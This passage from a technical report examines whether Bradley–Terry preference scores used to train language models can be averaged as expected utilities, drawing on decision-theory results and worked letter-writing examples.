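Omar, Ruth and Ines all choose between finished letters with Bradley–Terry probabilities. They differ only in what they average when they compare gambles. Omar averages the strengths, exp(r). Ruth averages the scores, r. Ines averages each letter's chance of beating A, which is σ(r) because A has a score of 0. A's chance against itself counts as one half.

Each person's indifference probability p for B follows from the averages:

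p · u(C) + (1 − p) · u(A) = u(B), so p = (u(B) − u(A)) / (u(C) − u(A)).

The last column of the table comes from stretching each scale to run from 0 to 4 and putting it into the penalized objective, with β = 1 and the same reference policy as before.

| Person | Number averaged | A | B | C | Indifference probability for B | Share of B in the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Strength | 1 | 4.48 | 54.6 | 0.065 | 6% |
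| Ruth | Score | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.375 | 18% |
| Ines | Win rate against A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 41% |

Omar, Ruth and Ines each choose between getting the adequate letter for sure and using a policy that writes the excellent letter one time in ten and the useless letter otherwise. Omar chooses the policy, while Ruth and Ines choose the adequate letter. If the policy writes the excellent letter half the time, Ruth chooses it too, but Ines still refuses. These choices can all be reasonable. Omar might be collecting examples for a book and happy to throw most of them away, while Ines might have to send the first letter she gets. All three could still agree about which letters are better, and waver equally often when comparing them.

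Even "win rate" does not define a single scale, because it depends on the opponent. A person who averaged each letter's chance of beating B would have an indifference probability of 0.43, and one who averaged its chance of beating C would have 0.12. All of these people would make the same comparisons between sure outputs.

The gap also affects averages over a population. Aouad and colleagues base their use of average utility on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which they concede concerns utilities for gambles. Comparisons collected in a town of people like Ines would look the same as those from a town of people like Omar, but the first town would be better off with adequate letters than with a coin toss between A and C, and the second would be better off with the coin toss.

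### Is averaging scores the natural default?

Simplicity does not favor Ruth's rule over Omar's, because each uses a single set of numbers both to choose between letters and to rank gambles. Omar picks i over j with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j) and ranks gambles by their average w. Bradley and Terry's original formula used strengths, and Lambert describes the change to scores as a common reparametrization. This reparametrization leaves every predicted choice the same but changes the result of averaging.

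You can add a constant to vNM utilities or multiply them by a positive number without changing the preferences they represent. Scores allow only the addition and strengths only the multiplication, so scores don't behave more like vNM utilities than strengths do, either.

The derivation from random utilities does not settle the matter in favour of scores, even though it adds the noise to them. Batley (2007) shows why in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*. Economists originally defined random utility models entirely in terms of order. In Batley's example, a person chooses among three options on five occasions. One option always has a utility of 2, another always has a utility of 3, and the third has a utility of 4 on two occasions and 1 on the others. The person picks the third option twice and the option with a utility of 3 the rest of the time. Squaring every utility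 changes none of the five choices, because the largest number on each occasion stays the largest.

The same reasoning applies to the letters. Each letter's noisy total is its score plus Gumbel noise. Taking exponentials turns that total into a strength multiplied by a random factor, and the person still picks the letter with the larger value. Additive noise on scores and multiplicative noise on strengths therefore describe the same choices, so nobody could tell from the choices whether the person perceives scores or strengths, let alone which of the two the person would average.

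Batley calls a model a Fechner model if the probability of choosing one option over another increases with the difference in their values. These values are fixed up to an increasing linear transformation, provided one rescales the noise with them. vNM utilities are also fixed up to an increasing linear transformation, but this doesn't imply that the two scales are the same.

That doesn't follow, because meaningful differences on a scale don't guarantee that its averages rank gambles correctly. For example, the side lengths and areas of square tiles are both definite quantities once someone chooses a unit. But a tile with sides of 5 is above the average of two tiles with sides of 1 and 8 in side length (5 against 4.5) and below it in area (25 against 32.5). Batley accepts the Fechner model as a practical tool as long as its users draw only ordinal conclusions, and remarks in a footnote that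 taking expectations already seems to imply something more than order.

### How much the scores owe to the noise assumption

So far we have assumed that the logistic formula is exactly right. In practice, the scores are only as good as that assumption. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) argue in *Time Will Tell* that an analyst can learn nothing about preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the distribution of the noise, and can reach any conclusion by choosing a suitable assumption. The analyst can't verify these assumptions from the choices because nobody observes the noisy utilities directly.

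Suppose a person values one letter above another by 1 on 70% of occasions and below it by 3 on the other 30%. The person picks the first letter 70% of the time, so the logistic formula gives it a score 0.85 higher. But the person's average valuation of the first letter is 0.2 lower, so the scores reverse the order of the average valuations. Symmetric noise would rule out this reversal. The step from utilities to scores can therefore introduce an error even when the comparisons involve no gambles.

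Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times, because people decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. In the example, the person would pick the second letter rarely but quickly, which would alert the analyst that something was wrong. They prove that if people don't make the less popular choice much faster than the popular one, the analyst can infer the direction of the preference without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. If the analyst also assumes a Fechner model, they can use response times to predict exact choice probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared yet.

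Response times let comparisons establish more, but they still can't distinguish Omar, Ruth and Ines, because all three could take equally long over every pair of letters. Response times replace an assumption about how people choose between sure outputs, and the missing function f doesn't describe those choices.

### Theorems that seem to say otherwise

A group of theorems about reward learning appears to contradict all this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions would generate the same data, even in unlimited amounts. If two such functions lead to different policies, the data are not enough to choose a policy.

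They consider a machine that moves through a series of states by taking actions. A trajectory is one complete run, a fragment is a finite piece of one, and the return of either is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. The table leaves out rewards for steps that can never occur, which no data of these kinds can determine.

| Data | What they determine |
|---|---|
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the order of the rewards and which of them are zero; at most the rewards up to a positive multiplier |
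| Comparisons of fragments with logistic noise | The rewards exactly |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories with logistic noise | The returns up to an added constant |
| Preferences between gambles over complete trajectories | The returns up to an added constant and a positive multiplier |

Theorem 3.10 gives a pair of bounds for noiseless comparisons because how much they determine about the rewards depends on the environment. In some environments, any increasing transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero would produce the same comparisons, while in others only a change of unit would. Longer fragments can help because their returns add up several rewards, so a comparison can set one large reward against a few small ones. This isn't possible when a finished letter gets only a single score.

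With logistic noise, comparisons of fragments determine even the zero of the returns (Theorem 3.8), because they include an empty fragment whose return is zero. Comparisons of complete trajectories leave one kind of change to the rewards undetectable (Theorem 3.9). This change assigns each state s a number Φ(s), with the same value k for every starting state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted rewards along a whole trajectory, each state's number cancels except the first, so every return falls by k, an additive constant that Bradley–Terry scores always leave undetermined.

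Preferences between gambles (Theorem 3.12) leave both the same constant and the unit undetermined. So noisy comparisons between sure trajectories determine everything that preferences between gambles do, and the unit as well. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons also reveal more than noiseless ones, because the logistic noise carries information about the size of the differences. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and would not hold for many other kinds.

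This follows from the definitions, because both models use the same return, G. In the model of noisy comparisons, the person picks the second trajectory over the first with probability σ(β(G₂ − G₁)), where β here measures how consistently the person chooses. In the model of gambles, the person ranks gambles by their average G. In this set-up, anything that determines a person's G from the noise therefore also determines their attitude to gambles.

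If the noise follows G and the person ranks gambles by the average of f(G), the theorem about noisy comparisons still holds, and the comparisons still recover G. Choices between gambles would instead recover the utilities f(G). For the letters, noisy comparisons recover 0, 1.5 and 4 for all three people. Choices between gambles would recover 0, 0.065 and 1 for Omar, 0, 0.375 and 1 for Ruth, and 0, 0.66 and 1 for Ines.

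In the theorems, noisy comparisons add the unit, meaning the size of the gaps relative to the noise. Since vNM utilities have no natural unit, this extra information doesn't help answer questions about gambles. The relative spacing of the utilities does matter for gambles, but noisy comparisons determine it only because the set-up uses the same function for comparisons and gambles. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to follow the assumed process exactly.

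A KL penalty generally makes the spacing matter even for a single prompt, but Aouad and colleagues note a partial exception. If the reference policy already writes better outputs more often than worse ones, the optimized policy will too on any scale with the right order, and the spacing will affect only the proportions. This exception doesn't apply to the letter example, because the reference policy there writes the worst letter most often.

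### Preferences between whole models

A developer also has to trade one prompt against another, as with the plain and elaborate styles of letter. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, therefore start from a developer's preferences between whole models. They treat a model as a policy and assume that the developer's preferences between policies satisfy the four vNM axioms. Their Theorem A.1 states that this is true if and only if some function r(x, y) exists such that the developer always prefers the policy with the higher value of

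Σ over prompts x, Σ over responses y, of π(y|x) · r(x, y).

Whitfill and Slocum prove it by translating a known theorem about decisions under uncertainty. In that theorem, a person chooses an act without knowing which state of the world will occur, and the act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state. In the translation, states become prompts, outcomes become responses, and an act becomes a model. The usual theory assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. They drop this assumption because the same response can be excellent for one prompt and useless for another.

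The reason the value splits into a sum over prompts is easy to see with two prompts and two styles. Mix a model that is plain on both prompts with one that is elaborate on both, half and half for each prompt. The result uses each style half the time on each prompt. Mixing a model that is plain on the first prompt and elaborate on the second with its mirror image gives exactly the same policy. Because the four axioms make the value of a half-and-half mixture the average of the two values,

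U(plain, plain) + U(elaborate, elaborate) = U(plain, elaborate) + U(elaborate, plain).

Rearranging the equation shows that a change of style on the second prompt adds the same amount whatever the model does on the first. This is a substantial assumption. If a developer wants one consistent style and doesn't mind which, their preferences violate the equation and therefore the independence axiom.

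The formula has no separate weight for how often each prompt arrives. A common, low-stakes prompt can contribute as much as a rare, high-stakes one, because r(x, y) covers both frequency and importance.

By Theorem A.2, two functions r and r′ represent the same preferences between models exactly when r(x, y) = a · r′(x, y) + b(x), with one positive multiplier a for all prompts and a separate constant b(x) for each. The constants don't affect preferences because they add the same amount to every model's value. The multiplier must be the same for all prompts because doubling r on one prompt alone would double that prompt's weight in trade-offs against other prompts.

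Bradley–Terry scores are also fixed only up to a separate constant for each prompt, since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. But the noise in annotators' choices on each prompt sets the unit for that prompt's scores. If annotators choose less consistently on legal questions than on spelling, the score gaps on legal questions shrink and those prompts count for less in training. The scores would agree with the developer's r only if the noise matched how the developer trades off legal questions against spelling.

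### The impossibility theorem and its reach

Whitfill and Slocum prove in Theorem 4.1 that if an algorithm's data record only which of two responses is better, it cannot select the most preferred feasible model for every set of feasible models and every preference that satisfies the axioms.

The proof uses two prompts and two models. Suppose one prompt asks about the dose of a medicine and the other asks for the letter to the landlord. The careful model answers the medical question better, the eloquent model writes the better letter, and no other models are feasible. One developer values the better medical answer at 3 and the better letter at 1, so prefers the careful model. Another values them at 1 and 3, so prefers the eloquent model. They agree on which response is better for each prompt, so they supply identical data. The algorithm therefore selects the same model for both developers,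 which is wrong for one of them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often an algorithm would choose badly. It also doesn't apply when a model can give the best response to every prompt at once. Trades of this kind do happen in training. 27% of the validation examples that Whitfill and Slocum tracked in a DPO run had a higher loss than at the start.

Their proof also shows something the theorem doesn't state, which is that the two developers can agree about every sure comparison and every gamble between responses to the same prompt and still disagree about the models. Measuring vNM utilities separately on each prompt would therefore not settle the trade between the medical answer and the letter, because each prompt's utilities would have their own unit. One prompt is enough for an impossibility of the same kind if the feasible policies are "always write B" and "toss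 a coin between A and C", since Ruth and Ines rank A, B and C identically but want different policies.

A defender of Bradley–Terry scores could object that the theorem assumes bare win-or-loss labels, whereas real choices are noisy. A developer who values the medical answer at 3 might choose it 95% of the time, and one who values it at 1 might choose it 73% of the time. Their data would then differ, and the proof would fail.

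This reply is correct if choice frequencies follow the logistic formula with the developer's own r. But that is an extra assumption, which doesn't follow from the four axioms or the comparisons. Without it, the two developers can choose with the same frequencies on every pair of responses and differ only in how they weigh the prompts. The same proof then works with frequencies in place of labels. The same change works for the single prompt, since Ruth and Ines already have the same frequencies.

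Whitfill and Slocum also doubt the extra assumption, because people can recognize a trivial improvement as reliably as a vital one. They compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice, and propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response. Even a developer who accepts the assumption usually has only one label per pair, which isn't enough to distinguish a 73% preference from a 95% one. The developer therefore has to estimate the frequency from other pairs that the reward model treats as similar.

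## Assumptions under which one scale serves both purposes

Anyone who wants to average Bradley–Terry scores needs an assumption that links wavering between finished outputs to preferences between gambles. The most direct one is that people waver between gambles in the same way as they waver between sure things. Suppose a person picks gamble L over gamble M with probability

P(L ≻ M) = F( E u(L) − E u(M) ).

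Here E u(L) is the average vNM utility of L's possible outcomes, and F is an increasing function with F(z) + F(−z) = 1. This is a Fechner model in which the value of a gamble is its expected utility. For two sure outputs, the formula becomes P(i ≻ j) = F(u_i − u_j). If F is a logistic function of any scale, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and its scores equal the utilities up to a choice of unit and an added constant.

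Averaging scores would be right for this person. Of Ruth, Omar and Ines, only Ruth could fit the description, because she averages scores, while Omar averages strengths and Ines averages win rates against A.

The shape of F matters too. Suppose F is the cumulative normal curve, and the utility gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1. The person picks B over A 84% of the time, C over B 84% of the time and C over A 98% of the time. The log-odds are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two log-odds should add up to the third, so no set of scores fits all three.

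### Axioms for choices between gambles

*Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty* (Dagsvik, 2006) derives this model from conditions on how often a person picks one gamble over another. The first group of conditions comes from Debreu (1958). The main one is the quadruple condition: L₁ beats L₂ at least as often as L₃ beats L₄ exactly when L₁ beats L₃ at least as often as L₂ beats L₄. Any model based on differences in some value f has this property, since f₁ − f₂ ≥ f₃ − f₄ and f₁ − f₃ ≥ f₂ − f₄ both rearrange to f₁ + f₄ ≥ f₂ + f₃.

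Debreu also assumed that the choice probabilities have no gaps. For example, if L₁ beats one gamble 60% of the time and another 80% of the time, it must beat some gamble exactly 70% of the time. Three letters alone can't satisfy this, but gambles over them can. These conditions, together with the requirement that the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1, hold exactly when every gamble has a value f and choice probabilities depend only on differences in f.

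This does not by itself justify averaging, because nothing yet connects a gamble's value to the values of its outcomes. A coin toss between A and C could be worth less than A. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, doesn't establish this connection either. Under the axiom, the odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. Those odds must then be exp(f₁)/exp(f₂), which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to gambles and determines the shape of F. But Dagsvik points out that the axiom still leaves the structure of f completely open.

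The obvious next step is to add the vNM axioms. Dagsvik restates continuity and independence for someone who wavers, by counting a gamble as preferred if the person picks it more than half the time. Independence then means that if the person picks L over M at least half the time, this remains true after mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Adding these two axioms to Debreu's conditions gives

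P(L ≻ M) = F( h(E u(L)) − h(E u(M)) ),

where h can be any strictly increasing function. The score of a sure output is therefore h(u), and the axioms don't say what h is. This is the same gap that sure comparisons left open, now seen from the other side.

Omar, Ruth and Ines can all satisfy every condition so far. For Omar, h is the logarithm, for Ruth a straight line, and for Ines the log-odds function, log(u/(1 − u)). Luce and Patrick Suppes described Omar's rule in 1965 as the strict expected utility model, in which a person chooses each gamble with probability proportional to its expected utility. Dagsvik shows that Omar's rule is one of the few possibilities left for monetary gambles if multiplying all the prizes by the same factor never changes a choice probability. In another, h is a straight line and the utility of money is logarithmic.

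To get a straight line in general, Dagsvik replaces independence with strong independence. Under this assumption, if a person picks L over M at least as often as L* over M*, the same must hold after each of the four gambles is mixed with the same other gamble in the same proportion.

Omar's preferences between gambles satisfy all four vNM axioms, but he violates the condition that equal choice frequencies stay equal when every output is mixed evenly with the same output. Given outputs with strengths 1, 3 and 9, he picks the second over the first 75% of the time, and the third over the second 75% of the time. Mixing each evenly with the output of strength 1 changes the average strengths to 1, 2 and 5. He then picks the second mixture over the first 67% of the time, and the third over the second 71% of the time.

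If strong independence replaces ordinary independence, h must be a straight line. Adding Luce's axiom makes F logistic, so the Bradley–Terry scores of sure outputs are vNM utilities and averaging them is justified. This conclusion requires an assumption about how often people choose one gamble over another, which goes beyond the vNM axioms and cannot be tested by comparing finished outputs.

### The fall from 90% to 75%

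Choices between gambles can test it. Suppose a person picks B over A 90% of the time. Offer them instead an even gamble between B and some other output N, against an even gamble between A and N. The difference in expected utility is

½u(B) + ½u(N) − ½u(A) − ½u(N) = ½( u(B) − u(A) ).

Suppose a person picks output B over output A 90% of the time. They then choose between two gambles, one giving B or a third output N with equal probability, and the other giving A or N with equal probability. If the scores are expected-utility values, the utility of N cancels and the gap between the gambles is half the gap between B and A. If the choice probability is a logistic function of that gap, the log-odds halve as well. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the person should pick the gamble containing B 75% of the time. If B and A each have only a 25% chance and N has the remaining 75%, the figure should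 be 63%.

The prediction requires the frequency to fall by a specific amount, and that amount must be the same for every N. In the letters example, Omar, Ruth and Ines all pick B over A 82% of the time, so each is predicted to pick the even gamble containing B over the one containing A 68% of the time. The table shows how often each would make that choice if they followed the formula with their own h and a logistic F.

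| Person | N is letter A | N is letter B | N is letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 73% | 62% | 52% |
| Ruth | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Ines | 66% | 70% | 76% |

Only Ruth's figure stays the same. Omar barely notices the difference between A and B when both gambles offer an even chance of C, because C is so much stronger than either. Ines notices the difference most in that case. The useless letter would be a poor choice for N, since 66% and 68% are hard to tell apart without thousands of choices.

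The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy made the irrelevance of N an axiom, common consequence independence. *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) restates his result that this axiom and three milder ones hold exactly when choice probabilities depend on differences in expected utility through a function F, which may be flat in places. The milder axioms are continuity, strong stochastic transitivity, and the requirement that the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1. Strong stochastic transitivity means that a person who usually picks a over b and b over c must pick a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices.

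Ryan then shows that common consequence independence has two effects, and splits it into a weaker axiom for each. The first ensures that preferences between gambles follow an average utility. The second, stochastic symmetry, concerns the noise in choices. In its simplest form, it requires that the better of two outputs beat an even gamble between them exactly as often as the gamble beats the worse output.

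Ruth prefers C to a coin toss between A and C 88% of the time, and she prefers the toss to A 88% of the time. For Omar the two figures are 66% and 97%, and for Ines they are 95% and 74%. A developer could run this test with two outputs and a coin. All three people satisfy the axiom about average utility, so for people like them the case for averaging scores depends on symmetry, meaning that the two percentages are equal, as they are for Ruth.

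Ryan reports that experimental data collected by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden firmly reject common consequence independence. That result alone doesn't show whether expected utility or the model of noise is wrong, which is the reason for splitting the axiom.

### Utilities that vary from one occasion to the next

A person who follows expected utility theory in every choice can also fail the 75% test. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) contrast the Fechner model with random expected utility, which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer axiomatized in 2006. In random expected utility, the person's utility function varies from one occasion to the next, but on each occasion they pick the gamble with the higher expected utility under their current function.

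Under this model the person picks the even gamble of B and N over the even gamble of A and N whenever

½u(B) + ½u(N) > ½u(A) + ½u(N).

This is the same condition as u(B) > u(A), which holds on 90% of occasions, so the figure stays at 90%. Gul and Pesendorfer made this invariance their main axiom, which they called linearity, and regarded it as the proper version of vNM independence for people who waver.

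The usual version of the Fechner model adds separate noise to the value of each gamble as a whole. Random expected utility adds noise to the values of the outcomes instead, so two gambles that share an outcome also share the noise in its value. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider the usual Fechner model questionable as a version of expected utility theory, partly because its noisy values on any given occasion almost never have the expected-utility form.

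They also give an example in which a person never picks $10 for certain over a 90% chance of $30. The expected utilities are 8 and 10.8, and the noise on each gamble lies between −1 and 1, which is too little to reverse the order. Dividing both chances of winning by four reduces the expected utilities to 2 and 2.7 but leaves the noise unchanged, so the person now picks the $10 gamble 21% of the time.

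The Fechner model can also imply that people barely favor a plainly better option. Suppose one policy writes the excellent letter (C) 51% of the time and another writes it 50% of the time, and both write the useless letter (A) otherwise. The first policy is better for anyone who prefers C to A. With scores as utilities, the gap in expected utility is 0.04, so a person who follows the Fechner model picks the first policy only 51% of the time. Under random expected utility, a person picks it whenever u(C) exceeds u(A), which is 98% of the time. The 98% figure is much more plausible for someone who understands the percentages.

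A drop from 90% to 75% would therefore support one model of expected utility with noise and refute the other. Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend checking only whether mixing changes which gamble the person picks more than half the time, which neither model allows. Their test is a sensible check on expected utility theory, but Omar, Ruth and Ines all pass it, so a developer can't use it to decide which numbers to average.

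Random expected utility can produce Bradley–Terry choices between finished outputs. For example, each occasion's utilities can be the scores plus Gumbel noise, as in the usual derivation of the formula. Taking exponentials of these noisy scores leaves every choice between outputs unchanged but can reverse a choice between gambles. Suppose that on one occasion the noisy scores for A, B and C are 0.2, 2 and 3.5. If these are the person's utilities, a coin toss between A and C is worth 1.85, so the person prefers B. If the utilities are the exponentials of these scores, B is worth 7.4 and the coin toss is worth 17.2, so the person prefers the toss.

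Averaging scores could be justified by assuming that the noise adds to utilities on the score scale, but this would also require comparing the size of a person's utilities on different days, and the person's choices provide no basis for doing so. Gumbel noise has the same mean for every output, so under this assumption a policy's expected utility, averaged over occasions, would equal its average score plus a constant. Maximizing the average score would then maximize the person's utility averaged over their changing moods. However, the utilities for each occasion have their own arbitrary unit. Doubling them all on days when the person feels cautious changes no choice, even between gambles, but gives those days more weight in the average.

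### Strength of preference and relative risk attitude

Another defence of averaging starts from how much better one sure output is than another. Many people would take 500,000 francs for certain over an even chance of 1,500,000 francs or nothing, although the gamble pays 750,000 on average. Bouyssou and Vansnick open *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque* ("Cardinal utility" under certainty and choice under risk) with this example. They observe that the choice need not come from a dislike of risk, because for many people 1,500,000 francs is not three times as good as 500,000.

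A riskless value function v is meant to represent only that first element. It assigns numbers to sure outcomes so that v(x) − v(y) is at least v(z) − v(w) exactly when the person prefers x to y at least as strongly as z to w. If Bradley–Terry scores measured v, and v were the same as vNM utility, averaging scores would be justified without any assumptions about how people's choices between gambles vary.

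Bouyssou and Vansnick work out when v and the vNM utility u coincide. In their simplest result, the condition is that whenever an outcome y is exactly as good as an even gamble between x and z, the person prefers x to y exactly as strongly as y to z. If both functions exist and every gamble has a sure outcome that is exactly as good, this condition is enough to make v and u the same up to a positive affine transformation.

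They consider the requirement of a matching sure outcome mild for money, where someone can always adjust the amount by a franc. The requirement is much stronger for letters. With only A, B and C, a coin toss between A and C will usually match none of them, so the condition can't be applied.

Bouyssou and Vansnick also give a condition that works without matching outcomes. An even gamble between x and w must be at least as good as an even gamble between y and z exactly when the person prefers x to y at least as strongly as z to w. With few outcomes, this condition may not determine the scale. In one of their examples, three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 3 and riskless values 0, 1 and 4. On both scales, the preference for the top outcome over the middle one is stronger than the preference for the middle outcome over the bottom one. Yet the indifference probability for the middle outcome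 is 1/3 on the first scale and would be 1/4 on the second. A developer would need many letters of intermediate quality to tell the two scales apart by comparing strengths of preference.

If u and v differ, the relation between them measures attitude to risk without reference to money or any other outside quantity. In 1982, James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed measuring relative risk attitude by −g″(v)/g′(v), where u = g(v) and g is an increasing function. This measure is positive when g is concave. It separates the two explanations of a high indifference probability, since a high opinion of the middle outcome raises its v, while a dislike of risk makes g concave.

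Suppose the scores measure v for Omar, Ruth and Ines. Ruth's g is a straight line, so her relative risk aversion is zero. Omar's g is the exponential function, so his is −1 everywhere and he is risk-seeking. Ines's g is the logistic function, and her relative risk aversion rises from 0 at letter A to 0.64 at B and 0.96 at C. But suppose instead that Omar's riskless values are the strengths. Then he thinks C is enormously better than B, and his relative risk aversion is zero too. Calling him risk-seeking therefore assumes that the scores measure how strongly he prefers one letter to another.

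Maurice Allais and David Bell independently proposed a condition that narrows down g. If a person is indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome, they must remain indifferent when the riskless value of the sure outcome and of every outcome of the gamble rises by the same amount. Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that, under this condition, g must be either a straight line or an exponential when outcomes vary continuously, as money does, and u and v are smooth. The only unknown in g is then the constant relative risk attitude.

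This would help a developer who trusted the scores as riskless values, because a single indifference probability would determine the unknown constant. For example, the person who requires a 60% chance of C before giving up B would have a constant of about 0.48, and the developer could convert every score into a utility with the formula u = −exp(−0.48r). But the condition excludes Ines, who becomes more cautious as the letters get better, even though the vNM axioms allow her preferences.

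### Whether a rational person needs two scales

Economists argued about how vNM utility relates to riskless value at a conference in Paris in 1952. According to Bouyssou and Vansnick, Allais held that a theory of risk should start from riskless values and then allow for their spread around the average. He also held that vNM utility, if it existed, had to be the same as riskless value, which would leave no room in expected utility theory for a dislike of spread. Some of the theory's supporters replied that riskless values didn't exist or couldn't be measured. Others, including Luce and Howard Raiffa, replied that the two functions represent different things and have no reason to coincide. On this view, vNM utility already includes the person's attitude to spread.

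Bouyssou and Vansnick reject one of Allais's proofs that u and v must coincide, but they have some sympathy with the conclusion. They imagine a person who can compare strengths of preference and who also accepts the vNM axioms as a guide to rational choice. This person might justify a difference between u and v by citing the thrill or dread of taking a risk, regret over a choice that turned out badly, disappointment at a poor draw, or trouble grasping probabilities. But the models of these feelings that Bouyssou and Vansnick knew of all conflicted with a strict reading of the vNM axioms. They conclude that requiring u and v to coincide demands hardly more of a rational person than the axioms already do.

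This argument relies on the lack of a good explanation for a difference between the two scales, so it can't rule one out. For any increasing function g, there is a possible person who satisfies all four axioms. Someone might, without any regret or disappointment, give more weight to avoiding a useless letter than their strength of preference suggests. That attitude is consistent, though one could call it unreasonable.

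Still, the argument partly supports averaging. Bouyssou and Vansnick think an adviser may legitimately help people structure their preferences by treating u and v as the same, provided they accept the principle. A developer could openly adopt the same policy and collect careful ratings of how much better one letter is than another. The developer would then be deciding to rank gambles by the resulting numbers, and users could object to that decision.

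### Bernoulli's hypothesis and the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark debate

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about a person's good rather than strength of preference. John Broome's "Bernoulli's hypothesis" is the claim that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected amount of good for that person is at least as great. This is stronger than the claim that the ranking of gambles satisfies the vNM axioms. If gambles were ranked by the expected square root of a person's good, the ranking would satisfy the axioms, but it would be averse to risk about good and the hypothesis would be false.

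Broome is inclined to accept the hypothesis because it is unclear what amounts of good could be, apart from how they weigh against each other. If we learn that C is much better than B partly by seeing what risks of A are worth taking to get C, then there is no independent scale of good for the utilities to differ from. Someone who thinks we can judge amounts of good without considering risk will find this unconvincing.

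The dispute matters for adding up benefits across people. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that a weighted sum of individual vNM utilities represents society's preferences if individual and social preferences between gambles both satisfy the vNM axioms and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Harsanyi took this to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total welfare.

Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem might not measure welfare. Suppose two tenants each have vNM utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for letters A (useless), B (dull) and C (excellent), but the welfare each would get from those letters is 0, 0.4 and 1. Giving both tenants B yields a total utility of 1.2 and a total welfare of 0.8. Giving one tenant A and the other C yields a total of 1 on both scales. With equal weights, Harsanyi's rule ranks the first arrangement higher,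 while a utilitarian would prefer the second.

John Weymark developed Sen's objection in 1991 by pointing out that the vNM axioms only concern how a person ranks gambles, and that expected utility is one of several ways to represent that ranking. Baccelli and Mongin explain in *Choice-based cardinal utility* (2016) that if expected utility represents a person's preferences between gambles, so does its exponential. The vNM utilities of outcomes are unique up to a positive affine transformation only once we have decided to represent each gamble by the average utility of its outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem takes that decision as given, so it can't by itself show that averages of utility are averages of welfare.

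If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true and different people's utilities are in comparable units, then average vNM utility is average good, and maximizing it has the moral meaning Aouad and colleagues want. But the hypothesis only links utility to good, and Bradley–Terry scores are not defined as either. Anyone who defends using one scale for both purposes still has to show that how often people choose one output over another measures utility or good.

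### Choice frequency as a measure of strength

Baccelli and Mongin deny that the theory of noisy choice implies the natural assumption that people choose more consistently when they care more. Its axioms are about choice frequencies, not strength of preference, so the numbers derived from them need not measure strength of preference. Baccelli and Mongin add that economists developed these models for people who either have no stable ranking or make mistakes in acting on one. They think it would be odd to credit such people with a precise ranking of preference differences as well.

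They make the same complaint about vNM utilities. If a person prefers an even gamble between w and z to an even gamble between y and x, then u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). Reading this as a stronger preference for w over x than for y over z adds a meaning that the axioms don't contain. So even a successful 75% test would show only that the scores rank gambles correctly. Averaging requires nothing more when one person uses the policy, so if the Fechner model over gambles is true, a defender of averaging doesn't need to appeal to strength of preference.

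Leonard Savage gave an example in which how often someone chooses an option doesn't reflect how strongly he prefers it. A boy hesitates between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, and between the pony and a slightly better bicycle, but not between the two bicycles. If he picks the pony over the ordinary bicycle 55% of the time and the better bicycle over the pony 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that he picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60% of the time, when in fact he always does. The bicycles are easy to compare because they differ in only one respect, even if the improvement is quite small.

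Annotators easily recognize a spelling correction, whatever it is worth, just as the boy recognizes the better bicycle. A firm letter and a conciliatory one are hard to compare, like the pony and a bicycle, even if a great deal depends on the choice. A developer can detect this problem when the three frequencies in a set are inconsistent with one another, as the boy's are. If annotators compare only drafts that differ slightly, the inconsistency may never appear in the data.

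Baccelli and Mongin think one way of inferring strength of preference from choices is sound. In 1955 Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined an experiment, which Suppes never ran, in which a housewife owns a toaster and a waxer. She may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, and her choice reveals which exchange is the greater improvement. The method involves no risk and doesn't depend on how often she hesitates.

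Suppose letter A is useless, B is dull and C is excellent. A tenant who has similar disputes with two landlords holds A for one and B for the other, and may replace either the A with a B or the B with a C. Choosing the second exchange suggests that the difference in value between B and C is larger than the difference between A and B, as long as the value of each letter doesn't depend on what the tenant sends to the other landlord. Yet with only one dispute, the same tenant could still choose B over a coin toss between A and C.

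## Outputs whose consequences are uncertain

So far, this report has treated a finished letter as a sure outcome, because the annotator can read all of it before choosing. But the annotator still has to guess the letter's consequences, such as whether the landlord will pay or start eviction proceedings. Annotators also have to guess the consequences of medical advice, code that nobody has run, and an AI agent's decision to delete files. If choosing between two such outputs is choosing between two gambles, annotators' choices may already have been revealing their attitudes to gambles.

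### Advice that is right for most people

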